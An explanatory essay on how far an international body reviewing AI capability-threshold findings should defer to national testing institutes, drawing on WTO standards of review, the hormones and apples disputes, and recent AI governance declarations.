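# How far an international body should defer to national findings on AI capability thresholds

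## What is a national capability finding, and who might review it?

Several governments now run institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice build a biological weapon. Some researchers and political leaders want an international agreement that would attach legal consequences to the results. If a model proved capable enough, its developer would have to stop training it, or keep it off the market, until governments were satisfied that it was safe to continue. The test would usually take place in one country, but the agreement would bind many, so an international body would have to decide how much weight to give the national testers' conclusion.

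Deference means giving weight to another authority's conclusion because that authority reached it, beyond the weight of its stated reasons. International courts and trade tribunals have long argued about deference in cases ranging from food safety to human rights. The question is still hypothetical for AI because, as of December 2026, no international body has the power to review a national finding about an AI model. So far there are only a handful of political statements and treaty proposals, plus the test reports that national institutes already publish.

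### Thresholds, halts and institutes

A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that triggers an agreed consequence. One example could be the ability to complete a given cyberattack unaided. Under a conditional halt, a developer must stop training or release only if its model crosses the threshold.

Most existing rules and proposals are triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model, which is a cruder measure than its capabilities. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals for international agreements that had appeared since 2023. Most would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in a computation. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the reviewed proposals would start regulating at levels between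 10²¹ and 10²⁵. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) writes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but that governments use computation as a proxy because people often learn what a model can do only after its training has finished, or even after its release.

Computation also has the advantage of being a quantity. Two inspectors with the same records should arrive at nearly the same figure, although researchers still disagree about whether to count the computation that developers use after the main training run. An ability is harder to establish because somebody has to design a test, run it, interpret the result and compare it with the words of an agreement, and competent people can disagree at any of those steps. Most of the difficulty about deference comes from these possible disagreements. The two kinds of threshold can also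 be used together. Scholefield and colleagues describe computation as an "initial filter", after which, in many of the proposals, test results determine whether the developer may continue.

National institutes are the government bodies that test models and would make the findings. Scholefield and colleagues counted seven places with an AI safety institute or something similar by early 2025: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Britain's was founded in 2023 and is now named the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

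A model's home state is the state where its developer is based. For Anthropic, OpenAI and several of their main rivals, that is the United States, so an agreement that left all testing to the home state would rely most on the institute with the smaller budget.

### The four parts of a finding

A capability finding is an official conclusion about whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold. The institute may conclude that it has, that it has not, or that the possibility cannot be ruled out. The third conclusion is likely to be common, since testers often find worrying evidence without being able to settle the question.

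Two reports that the UK AI Security Institute published in April and May 2026 contain the kind of evidence on which such a finding would be based. The institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In the April report, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In the May report, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) did so in 6 of 10. No treaty threshold existed, and neither report declared that the model had crossed one. The institute was also testing a foreign developer's model, since Anthropic's home state is the United States.

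Turning results like these into a finding with legal effect would take four steps, and each can go wrong in a different way.

The test results record what happened, for example that this version of the model, with these tools and this much time, finished the attack three times out of ten. Disputes about the results concern whether the simulation worked properly, whether the testers logged the runs correctly, and how much they put into elicitation. Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues note that changes to the wording of prompts can significantly change how systems score. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or weak elicitation.

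The institute infers a model's capability from the test results. A model that gets through a simulated network might not get through a real one, where staff could notice an intruder and shut the system down. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. Righetti favours tests with unambiguous results, and gives the hypothetical example of a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's full ability, which an outsider will find hard to check.

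The next step is to apply the threshold's wording. Suppose an agreement had contained one of the three formulas below when the British reports came out.

| Illustrative threshold | April result (3 of 10) | May result (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the attack at least once in ten attempts | Crossed | Crossed |
| Completes the attack in at least half of ten attempts | Not crossed | Crossed |
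| Completes the attack in at least nine of ten attempts | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The states could accept every run as reported and still disagree about these rows. If the agreement said only "can complete the attack unaided", they would have to decide whether three successes in ten attempts amount to "can", leaving aside how much ten attempts prove statistically. They would also have to decide whether software that lets the model type commands into a computer counts as aid, and whether a finding about one checkpoint covers the next, given that the success count doubled between the two reports. These questions are about what the parties agreed to, and a testing institute has no special expertise in them.

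The last step is deciding how to respond to a finding. The same finding could lead to a meeting of governments, further tests, a ban on release or a halt to training. One proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors, would prohibit development above a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Choosing among such measures is a political decision, because governments have to weigh security against money and scientific benefit.

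The international body that would examine a national finding (the "reviewing body") could treat these parts differently. It might accept an institute's account of the ten runs but decide for itself what the threshold means.

Institutes have been modest about what their tests can support. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by the British institute that evaluations could not then "act as a 'certification' function", that is, give confident assurance that a system is safe. Testing has moved on in the two years since, but the statement shows the gap between what an institute publishes and what a treaty would need. A treaty would require a verdict, whereas the reports on Mythos Preview describe performance on a task.

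### Who is asking for an international reviewer

The most prominent request came on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), at the United Nations in New York. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

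That last clause is the closest any group of governments has come to endorsing a mandate for a reviewing body, but the signatories left open the central question of who establishes that a model has crossed a threshold. A home state's institute might announce it, the new institution might decide for itself, or any worried government might be able to raise the alarm. "Enable verification" is also vague, and could mean retesting the model or checking the testers' paperwork. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate both the institution and the thresholds.

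The consequence in the Call is also mild, since crossing a threshold would lead states to meet but wouldn't require anyone to stop work. A government has less reason to fight a finding that leads to a meeting than one that halts work at its largest company, so states may tolerate a fairly intrusive reviewer if they ever build the institution in this form. If crossing a threshold triggered a halt instead, every part of the finding would matter more.

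Twenty-two leaders signed at the start. They represent 20 states (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and the European Commission:

- in Europe, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain, along with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen;
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

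The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list, which is still open for endorsements. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day and urged member states to explore such an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

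The American absence matters most, because most of the important findings would concern American models. President Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails altogether. In a September post quoted by the Associated Press, he wrote that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the United States has one. A government with this view is very unlikely to let an international body overrule its own institute, though it might let that body read the institute's reports.

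After a video conference on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron's office published a separate French initiative, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and testing methods. The text cites the September Call as part of its groundwork. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six states that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan and Britain joined the talks but are not listed as signatories, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed too, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the document lacks teeth.

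CeSIA seems right about the declaration as an enforcement instrument, but the declaration may matter more for the review of findings than CeSIA allows. According to Al Bayan, the signatories also aim to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. A reviewer can compare the work of two institutes only if both report the same things, such as the number of attempts and the tools the model had.

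Britain has put its effort into the G20, the forum of large economies that it chairs in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the British presidency and work towards common principles and standards, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards: human control of AI systems, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how well companies manage those risks, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before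 the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Burnham was drawing on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him on 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Under his plan, independent experts would check companies, but the four safeguards do not include checks on the national institutes themselves. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on AI safety but needs the United States and China to join.

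### The last word in the written proposals

Researchers have gone further than governments and proposed institutions with real powers. Their proposals differ on whether the national institutes, a network of those institutes, or a central body would make the final decision about a model.

Scholefield and colleagues would assign review to an international network of AI safety institutes. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set a computation threshold above which auditors would examine the model itself, the developer's information security and its governance. The network would oversee the audits and could pause development "if risks are unacceptable". The home state's institute would be one of several members, and the others could stop a model that it had passed. The network would be judging risk, which is a broader matter than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This formula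 identifies who decides and on what ground, but it does not set a standard of review, the rule for how closely a reviewing body examines another authority's decision. If the British institute tested a model for six weeks and reported no danger, the formula would not settle whether the other members should start from that report or assess the model afresh.

Belfield would leave more authority with individual states. National regulators could eventually decide whether a developer may release a high-risk model, based on independent tests, and could order more tests or safeguards if the results fell short. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national regimes and monitor whether states comply. A state without a regime certified by the agency could not import advanced AI chips. Because such an agency reviews the quality of a country's system, a single doubtful finding would matter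 mainly as evidence of a problem with that system. States may find this easier to accept than case-by-case correction, but withdrawing a certificate is a slow and drastic response to one bad decision about one model.

Belfield models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Støre made the same comparison for the institution in the September Call, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Belfield's case rests on hardware. Frontier training needs huge, visible data centres, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for international inspection of computation. It applies poorly to capability findings, because an inspector can count chips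 but has to infer an ability from a model's behaviour under test.

Some proposals place the decisive judgement at the point when states consider lifting a limit. One is the draft agreement by Scher and co-authors (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the agreement would cap the computation that anyone may use for training, and Scher and co-authors suggest an established consensus on methods for aligning superintelligent AI as a condition for ending the restrictions. Someone would have to make a finding on whether that consensus exists.

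Finke's paper is about that problem. He examined a range of earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period of restrictions. The states would set up a new central body at the start of that period, and at its end this body would specify the conditions under which development can safely resume. Finke also considers a council of experts that would have to approve any rise in the limits, and he explains why governments might reject its advice. They may weigh the risks differently, with one state caring most about unemployment and the council about rogue systems, or they may simply be more or less cautious than the experts. Governments that foresee such disagreements would regard the council as a limit on their sovereignty, which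 makes them less likely to join.

He adds that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the wording of a condition, whether or not they meet its purpose, and that others may spend resources to keep the restrictions in place after they have stopped being useful. The same incentives apply equally to a threshold for halting. A national institute faces pressure from both sides, one of which often includes its country's largest developer.

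Finke assumes, pessimistically by his own account, that the signatories have no technical means of switching off each other's AI development, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. He would also let signatories withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a figure he takes from the fastest construction of a large AI data centre to date. Under these conditions, a reviewing body that overruled a major state's institute could not count on that state to stay in the agreement.

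## What degrees of deference can a reviewing body choose from?

Standards of review range from de novo review, in which the reviewing body decides the question afresh, to total deference, in which it accepts whatever the national authority concluded. Most international tribunals apply a standard somewhere in between, and their choice can decide who wins. States that lose cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) routinely complain that the panel was too intrusive or too deferential, according to *Standards of review in WTO panel proceedings*.

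In domestic law, "standard of review" usually describes how an appeal court treats a lower court's decision. Guzman (2009), in *Determining the Appropriate Standard of Review in WTO Disputes*, points out that WTO panels instead review a decision made by one of the litigants. A reviewing body for AI would be in the same position. An institute that clears its own country's model belongs to the government that would defend the clearance, so the reviewer could not assume that the institute was neutral.

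### One finding under five standards

In an invented case, an agreement sets its threshold at completing a given simulated cyberattack in at least half of all attempts. The home state's institute runs Model M twenty times, with a four-hour limit per run, and counts eight successes. It announces that "Model M has not crossed the threshold". In five of the twelve failures, time ran out while the model was still making progress. A second country's institute allowed eight hours per run and counted twelve successes in twenty. The home institute read those results, listed them in an annex and explained that it had kept to four hours to compare M with earlier models.

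| Standard | The reviewer's question | Does the finding survive? |
|---|---|---|
| De novo review | Has Model M crossed the threshold? | No, if the reviewer finds the eight-hour runs more convincing |
| Objective assessment | Does the evidence support the finding, and has the institute answered other plausible explanations? | No |
| Reasonableness review | Could a competent institute have reached this conclusion on this evidence? | Yes |
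| Procedural review | Did the institute take the required steps? | Yes |
| Total deference | Did the authorised institute make the finding? | Yes |

A de novo reviewer would weigh both sets of runs, form its own view of the time limit and replace the finding if it disagreed. Guzman sees merit in giving the decision to a neutral body, but objects that this would move a great deal of authority from states to the reviewer, including authority over how much risk a population should face.

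Article 11 of the WTO's rules on settling disputes calls for an "objective assessment". In a 1998 case about hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, held that this meant neither de novo review nor total deference. That leaves most of the range between them open, and Guzman concludes that Article 11 gives little or no guidance. The Appellate Body was more specific in a 2001 dispute over cotton yarn from Pakistan. It held that panels must not substitute their own judgement, but must check that the national authority's explanation responds to "other plausible interpretations of the data". The institute's explanation fails this test. Comparability is a decent reason for a four-hour limit, but it doesn't answer the suggestion that M lacked time, not ability, in those five runs. If two of them had gone on to succeed, M would have reached half. The reviewer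 would probably send the finding back for a better explanation, without declaring the threshold crossed.

Reasonableness review demands less. *The Post-Chevron Law of Deference for Investor-State Arbitration* (Kidane, 2025) quotes two tribunals that heard foreign investors' claims against states. One, in a case against Hungary, held that a state can be "mistaken without being unreasonable". The other, in a case against Ukraine, required proof that a state body had acted arbitrarily or capriciously, and held that a materially wrong decision was not enough. Under this standard, the home institute's finding would stand even if every member of the reviewing body preferred the eight-hour test, because the institute used a limit it had used before and eight successes in twenty is below half.

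Procedural review also favours the institute here, because the institute considered the foreign results and published its reasons. But procedural review can be the stricter test. If the institute had never opened the foreign results, its finding could fail procedural review and still survive reasonableness review, because a competent institute might have read them and reached the same conclusion. WTO panels are strict about whether an authority considered all the relevant facts, and Guzman thinks they should be. An outsider can usually tell which facts are relevant, and a government can make a weak decision look sound by leaving out an inconvenient fact.

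Under total deference, the reviewing body checks only whether the right national body issued the finding. States that agreed to this would be telling each other their findings without any international review of whether those findings were correct.

### Who has to prove what

The standard of review is easy to confuse with the rules about proof. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle a point. The standard of proof is how convinced the reviewer must be, such as "more likely than not" or "beyond reasonable doubt". Other rules determine which evidence the reviewer may see.

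A government that secures a lenient standard of review can lose the benefit if the agreement also gives it a heavy burden of proof. Suppose the agreement adopts reasonableness review, but lets the home state rely on a finding only if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that its testers gave the model enough time. Suppose also that the second institute never tested M, and nobody has run it for longer than four hours. The home state cannot prove that longer runs would have failed too, so it cannot rely on the finding, even though the reviewing body has rejected none of the institute's judgements. If the challenging state instead had to prove that four hours was too short, the same gap in the evidence would leave the finding in place.

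At the European Court of Human Rights, the strictness of review and the burden of proof tend to move together. The court gives states some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, which varies with the subject. McGoldrick (2016), in *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation*, explains that a wide margin generally means less strict review. Under a narrow margin, the state has to produce "compelling and very weighty reasons", and there may in effect be a presumption that it broke the convention. The negotiators of an AI agreement could set the strictness of review and the burden of proof separately.

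Limits on evidence can instead make a strict standard lenient. If a de novo reviewer could read only the institute's published report, and the report left out how the failed runs ended, the reviewer would see eight successes in twenty and probably agree. The reviewer would need the logs to make much use of the power to decide afresh.

### Article 17.6: one standard for facts, another for law

The Anti-Dumping Agreement is the only WTO agreement that contains explicit instructions on how closely panels should review national decisions. Dumping means exporting a product at less than its normal price. Cai (2007), in *Between Intensive Care and the Crematorium*, gives the example of a Sony camera that costs 75 euros less in the European Union than in Japan. The EU's authority investigates, finds dumping and imposes a 75-euro duty, and Japan complains to the WTO. The panel would then apply two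 tests under Article 17.6 of the agreement.

On questions of fact, a panel checks whether the authority established the facts properly and evaluated them in an "unbiased and objective" way. If it did, its evaluation stands even if the panel might have reached a different conclusion. Cai finds this workable because panels have few means of gathering facts and dumping cases depend on complicated estimates of prices and costs. *WTO Dispute Procedures, Standard of Review, and Deference to National Governments* (Croley and Jackson, 1996) compares the test with the "arbitrary and capricious" test in American law, but adds that Article 17.6 arguably requires panels to examine more closely how the authority found its facts.

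On questions of law, the panel first interprets the agreement under the customary rules for treaties. If a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, the panel must accept a national measure based on any of them. Opinio Juris' *The WTO Appellate Body and International Judicial Deference* (2006) compares this with *Chevron*, a 1984 US Supreme Court decision under which American courts accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. According to Cai, American negotiators wanted the word "reasonable" in the text but had to settle for "permissible" at the last minute.

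Croley and Jackson identified a flaw in the legal test early on. Under the customary rules set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must consider the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose, and may turn to the drafting history if the meaning is still unclear. These rules seem designed to produce one meaning, so a panel that follows them may never find two permissible readings, and the duty to defer would never arise. Cai reviewed the dumping cases up to 2007 and found panels and the Appellate Body increasingly willing to reject *Chevron*-style deference.

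In Model M's case, the number of runs and how each ended are facts, and a panel applying Article 17.6 would rarely overturn an institute's account of them. The meaning of "attempt" is a question of law. If a run that the testers cut short does not count as an attempt, M succeeded in eight of fifteen attempts, more than half, and has crossed the threshold. If such a clause permitted both readings, the home state could keep the one that counts those runs and clears its developer. Guzman opposes deference on legal questions because obligations would then vary from state to state. Outside dumping cases, WTO panels decide such questions de novo.

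The US Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron*, the American model for the clause, in *Loper Bright* (2024). Kidane reports the court's reasoning that courts, not agencies, have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Dorf (2026), in *Deference and the Rule of Law*, thinks the court was wrong and defends deference because agencies have expertise and are politically accountable. For a capability threshold, the court's reasoning is more persuasive, at least about the treaty's wording, because testers have no special expertise in interpreting it.

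### The case for deference, and its critics

Expertise and access to information are the most practical reasons to defer. Governments do not choose WTO panellists for their scientific knowledge, and panels have less time, money and staff than a national authority. Gerards (2011), in *Pluralism, Deference and the Margin of Appreciation Doctrine*, describes the European human rights court's "better placed" argument that an international court often knows too little about a country's circumstances and debates to judge its measures. Repeating an investigation is also expensive, and the second answer may be no more reliable than the first.

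Other reasons concern who has the right to decide. In *Chevron*, the Supreme Court noted that agencies answer to an elected president, whereas judges belong to neither political branch. Guzman adds that populations differ in the risks they will accept, and that a poor country may sensibly tolerate a larger health risk for economic gains. Respecting sovereignty is also prudent. Gerards values deferential review partly because it helps courts avoid open conflict with national authorities. Guzman (2005) warns in *Food Fears* that a tribunal that dictates health rules invites defiance, as when the European Community lost the beef case and kept its ban despite American sanctions.

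The main argument against deference is bias. Leaders answer to their own voters and will tend to read international commitments in their country's favour, so Guzman regards neutrality as the main advantage of an international tribunal. Deference can also shift the harm from a bad decision onto other states. It makes the rules uneven too, since two equally capable models could be treated differently because one came from a country with an undemanding institute.

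Guzman would vary the standard of review with the question. Panels would decide questions of law and verifiable data for themselves, apply intermediate review to mixed questions of fact and judgement, and defer heavily on the evaluation of science and on tolerance for risk. In *Food Fears* he goes further and opposes any substantive review of the science behind health measures. Panels would still review measures for procedural failings, discrimination and needless restrictions on trade, and he expects public scrutiny to expose most protectionist pretexts. He also doubts that strict review of the science achieves much while states may choose their own level of risk, because a protectionist government can always claim to tolerate almost no risk.

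Croley and Jackson asked whether the American *Chevron* doctrine could be applied at the WTO. They note that American courts deferred to an agency only over statutes it was charged with administering. No single national institute would have a comparable mandate to administer an AI agreement for all the parties. Cai argues that some of the strongest justifications for *Chevron* (efficiency, coordination and democracy) fail at the WTO. But she worries that ignoring deference altogether will weaken the support of large economies, and she would give more deference to an authority that had first examined whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

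Yuval Shany made the broadest case for deference in *Towards a General Margin of Appreciation Doctrine in International Law* (2005). He proposed that international courts generally should leave states some latitude in applying open-ended rules, provided the states act reasonably and in good faith. The European court requires more than reasonableness, care and good faith, as McGoldrick stresses. He also points out that the UN Human Rights Committee has explicitly rejected the doctrine, wrongly in his opinion.

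Andrew Legg, in *The Margin of Appreciation in International Human Rights Law* (2012), treats deference as the weight a court gives to reasons external to the merits of the case, such as the decision-maker's expertise or democratic standing. The reviewer then need not pick a step on the scale. It could give the four-hour limit extra weight because experienced testers chose it, and still find the foreign results weightier. This approach is more flexible than a fixed standard, but its outcomes are harder for a government to predict. Esmé Shirlow's *Judging at the Interface* (2021) treats deference as a question of how national and international institutions share the authority to decide. The Appellate Body similarly held in the beef case that the standard of review must reflect the balance between the powers states had conceded and those they had kept. If an AI agreement didn't specify a standard,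 the reviewing body would have to work out that balance itself.

### When the mistake harms people elsewhere

Several of these arguments assume that the people who bear a risk live in the state that accepted it. This holds for hormones in beef, where a government that regulates too loosely exposes its own consumers. It may not hold for AI, because if an institute wrongly clears a model that can break into networks, the model could be used against networks in any country.

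When a model's harms cross borders, democratic accountability no longer justifies deference. If an attacker uses the model to encrypt a hospital's records in Nairobi, the people harmed cannot vote out the government that misjudged it. Risk tolerance does not justify deference either, because a state may choose a level of danger for its own citizens but has no authority to choose one for Kenya's. The only part of the sovereignty argument that still applies is the practical concern that a powerful state might withdraw if it loses. That risk doesn't make the institute's finding more likely to be right, so it is a reason for caution about remedies more than for believing the finding.

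The national testers' expertise is still a reason to defer, since their skill does not depend on where the harm falls. But it matters only relative to the reviewing body's own expertise, so a body that employed its own testers would have less reason to defer than a WTO panel has. The home state's better information is another reason, but some of it comes from controlling access to the model, and an agreement could oblige the state to share that access. Cost is still a reason not to repeat every test, but it becomes a weaker one as the possible damage grows.

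Guzman's method therefore leads to a different standard of review for AI than for food. In food disputes, he leaves science to states because he thinks that stricter review would prevent little abuse and could do significant harm. He recommends intermediate review where expertise and neutrality both matter a great deal, as they do with a capability finding. His example is the panel in the cotton yarn dispute, which accepted the American method of collecting data because it was "not unjustifiable", without asking whether it was the best available. Under that standard, a reviewer of Model M would ask the home institute to justify its four-hour limit, and would give no weight to how much risk the home government is willing to accept.

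## How have WTO tribunals reviewed national scientific findings?

WTO tribunals have one of the longest records among international tribunals of reviewing the work of government scientists, through disputes about food, animals and plants. Since 1995 these disputes have come under the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement). "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health. In a typical case, a government has banned or restricted an import it concluded was dangerous, and the exporting country argues that the science doesn't support the restriction.

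### What the SPS Agreement requires

In its 1998 introduction to the agreement, reprinted in *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017), the WTO's secretariat explained that governments remain free to decide how safe their food should be. But domestic producers sometimes press for health rules to keep out foreign competitors, and the secretariat considered such rules an especially deceptive form of protectionism because their technical complexity makes them hard to challenge.

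Under Article 2.2 of the agreement, a state may apply a health measure only as far as necessary to protect life or health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 requires the state to base the measure on a risk assessment. For pests and plant diseases, the state must evaluate how likely the pest or disease is to enter and spread, and what damage would follow. For additives, contaminants and toxins in food, it must evaluate only the *potential* for harm to health, which is less demanding.

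Neven and Weiler (2006), commenting on a dispute over apple imports into Japan, emphasise that the agreement constrains health measures even when a state has neither discriminated nor protected its own producers.

Article 5.7 covers cases in which the evidence is too thin for a risk assessment. In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body described it as a temporary safety valve and set out four conditions:

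- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the state adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information that is available;
- the state seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment;
- the state reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A state must meet the first two requirements of Article 5.7 before it acts and the other two for as long as it keeps the measure. Evidence is "insufficient" if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, either quantitative or qualitative. A government that relies on Article 5.7 should be able to say what evidence is missing and how it plans to seek it, although it doesn't have to promise results.

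In SPS disputes, panels apply Article 11's "objective assessment" standard, which the Appellate Body had to work out case by case.

The Appellate Body noted in 2008 that, under WTO law, states have a right to restrict dangerous products but no duty to do so. Every dispute below therefore concerns a government that found a danger, and none is a direct precedent for reviewing a government that found none.

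### Hormones in beef, 1998

The European Communities (now the EU) banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO. For five of the six hormones, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had adopted standards that allowed the meat to be sold.

On appeal, the Europeans asked for deference to three things: the level of protection they had chosen, their scientific assessment of the hormones, and their unwillingness to accept any increase in the risk of cancer. They wanted the part of Article 17.6, the dumping clause, that covers the review of facts to apply to "all highly complex factual situations". The Appellate Body replied that ministers had planned to consider later whether the clause could apply more generally, so the ministers must have known that it covered only dumping. It rejected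 total deference, but it also ruled out de novo review because panels are poorly suited to redoing a scientific investigation.

The Appellate Body did protect national regulators in two other ways. The panel had required the Europeans to prove that their ban was justified because it was stricter than the Codex standards. The Appellate Body reversed this, holding that a complaining state must first present a case strong enough to succeed if unanswered, and that a government does not take on a special burden of proof by departing from an international standard. Such a burden would often penalize governments for choosing more protection.

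The second protection was for governments that rely on minority science. Most governments follow mainstream opinion, but the Appellate Body accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected sources", particularly if lives are at stake. A risk assessment does not have to reach a single conclusion, quantify the risk or show that it exceeds a minimum size. However, the risk must be more than the theoretical doubt that always remains because science can never prove a substance harmless.

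The Europeans still lost. Their studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle, which were the danger the ban was supposed to address. One of the panel's experts, George Lucier, thought that hormone-treated meat could cause a very small number of breast cancers. The Appellate Body held that this single opinion, which was not based on his own studies of the residues, could not outweigh the studies that pointed the other way. A minority view therefore needs to be supported by research on the specific danger.

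### Apples and fire blight, 2003

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Japan was free of it and, to keep it out, accepted American apples only if they were washed in chlorine and came from disease-free orchards that had a 500-metre buffer zone and were inspected three times a year. The United States argued that it exported only mature apples without symptoms, and that such apples do not spread the disease.

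The panel consulted experts and examined how the infection could spread from imported apples to plants in Japan. According to the Appellate Body, the panel found that mature apples without symptoms were unlikely to be infected, that their surfaces very rarely carried the bacteria, and that the bacteria would probably not survive on packing crates. An infected apple could carry live bacteria to Japan, but the disease would then have to pass from the fruit to a living plant through a series of events that the panel considered unlikely and that no experiment had demonstrated. The panel called the risk negligible and Japan's measure "clearly disproportionate" to it. It found no "rational or objective relationship" between the measure and the risk, and concluded that Japan was maintaining the measure without sufficient scientific evidence.

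In one ground of its appeal, Japan argued that a government should have some discretion in choosing and weighing scientific evidence, and that the panel should have favoured Japan's cautious approach over the experts' views. The Appellate Body disagreed. It reasoned that requiring a panel to adopt the importing state's way of reading the evidence would come close to the total deference that the Hormones ruling had excluded, and that the panel was entitled to give more weight to its experts.

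Japan also could not rely on Article 5.7, which applies only when scientific evidence is insufficient. Scientists had studied fire blight for about two centuries, and the Appellate Body held that uncertainty is different from insufficient evidence. A government that has plenty of evidence but remains unsure must still make a risk assessment. According to Prevost (2005), this ruling and earlier ones confined the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against serious threats before the science is complete, almost entirely to Article 5.7.

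Japan did win one argument about which risks it could consider. The United States objected to the panel's discussion of immature apples because it did not export them. Japan replied that inspectors make mistakes and exporters break rules, and cited a shipment from Washington State to Taiwan in which apples had contained moth larvae. The Appellate Body agreed that the panel could consider such failures in general, without proof that American controls were bad, because plant inspections rarely catch everything. So a state assessing a risk need not assume that another state's safeguards always work.

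### The hormones again, 2008

The Europeans kept their ban after 1998 and commissioned 17 new studies. Their scientific committee on veterinary health issued opinions in 1999, 2000 and 2002. It concluded that oestradiol-17β, a natural sex hormone, could start and promote tumours, and that no safe level could be set for it. The committee found the evidence on the other five hormones inadequate for a full assessment. In 2003 the Europeans replaced the old law with a permanent ban on meat from animals treated with oestradiol and a provisional ban, under Article 5.7, for the other five hormones. They believed they now complied with the 1998 ruling, but the United States and Canada disagreed and kept their trade sanctions. The Europeans then brought a case against the sanctions.

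The panel consulted six scientists, found that neither ban met the agreement's requirements, and was reversed on appeal. The Appellate Body used the occasion to explain what a panel should do. The state performs the risk assessment, and the panel reviews it. A panel that decides for itself whether the assessment is correct has become a risk assessor and exceeded its powers. It should ask whether the assessment has the support of "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", and proceed as follows:

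1. Identify the scientific basis on which the state adopted its measure.
2. Check that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree with it.
3. Assess whether the state's reasoning from the evidence is objective and coherent, so that its particular conclusions have sufficient support in the evidence it used.
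4. Decide whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the measure.

A panel may ask scientists for help at every step, but it may not ask them whether they would have done the national assessment in the same way or reached the same result.

These four steps are the WTO's most detailed method for reviewing expert work, and a reviewer of AI findings could start from them. The second step is easy to meet because a minority view is enough, but the third is stricter and requires the state to show how it got from its evidence to its conclusions.

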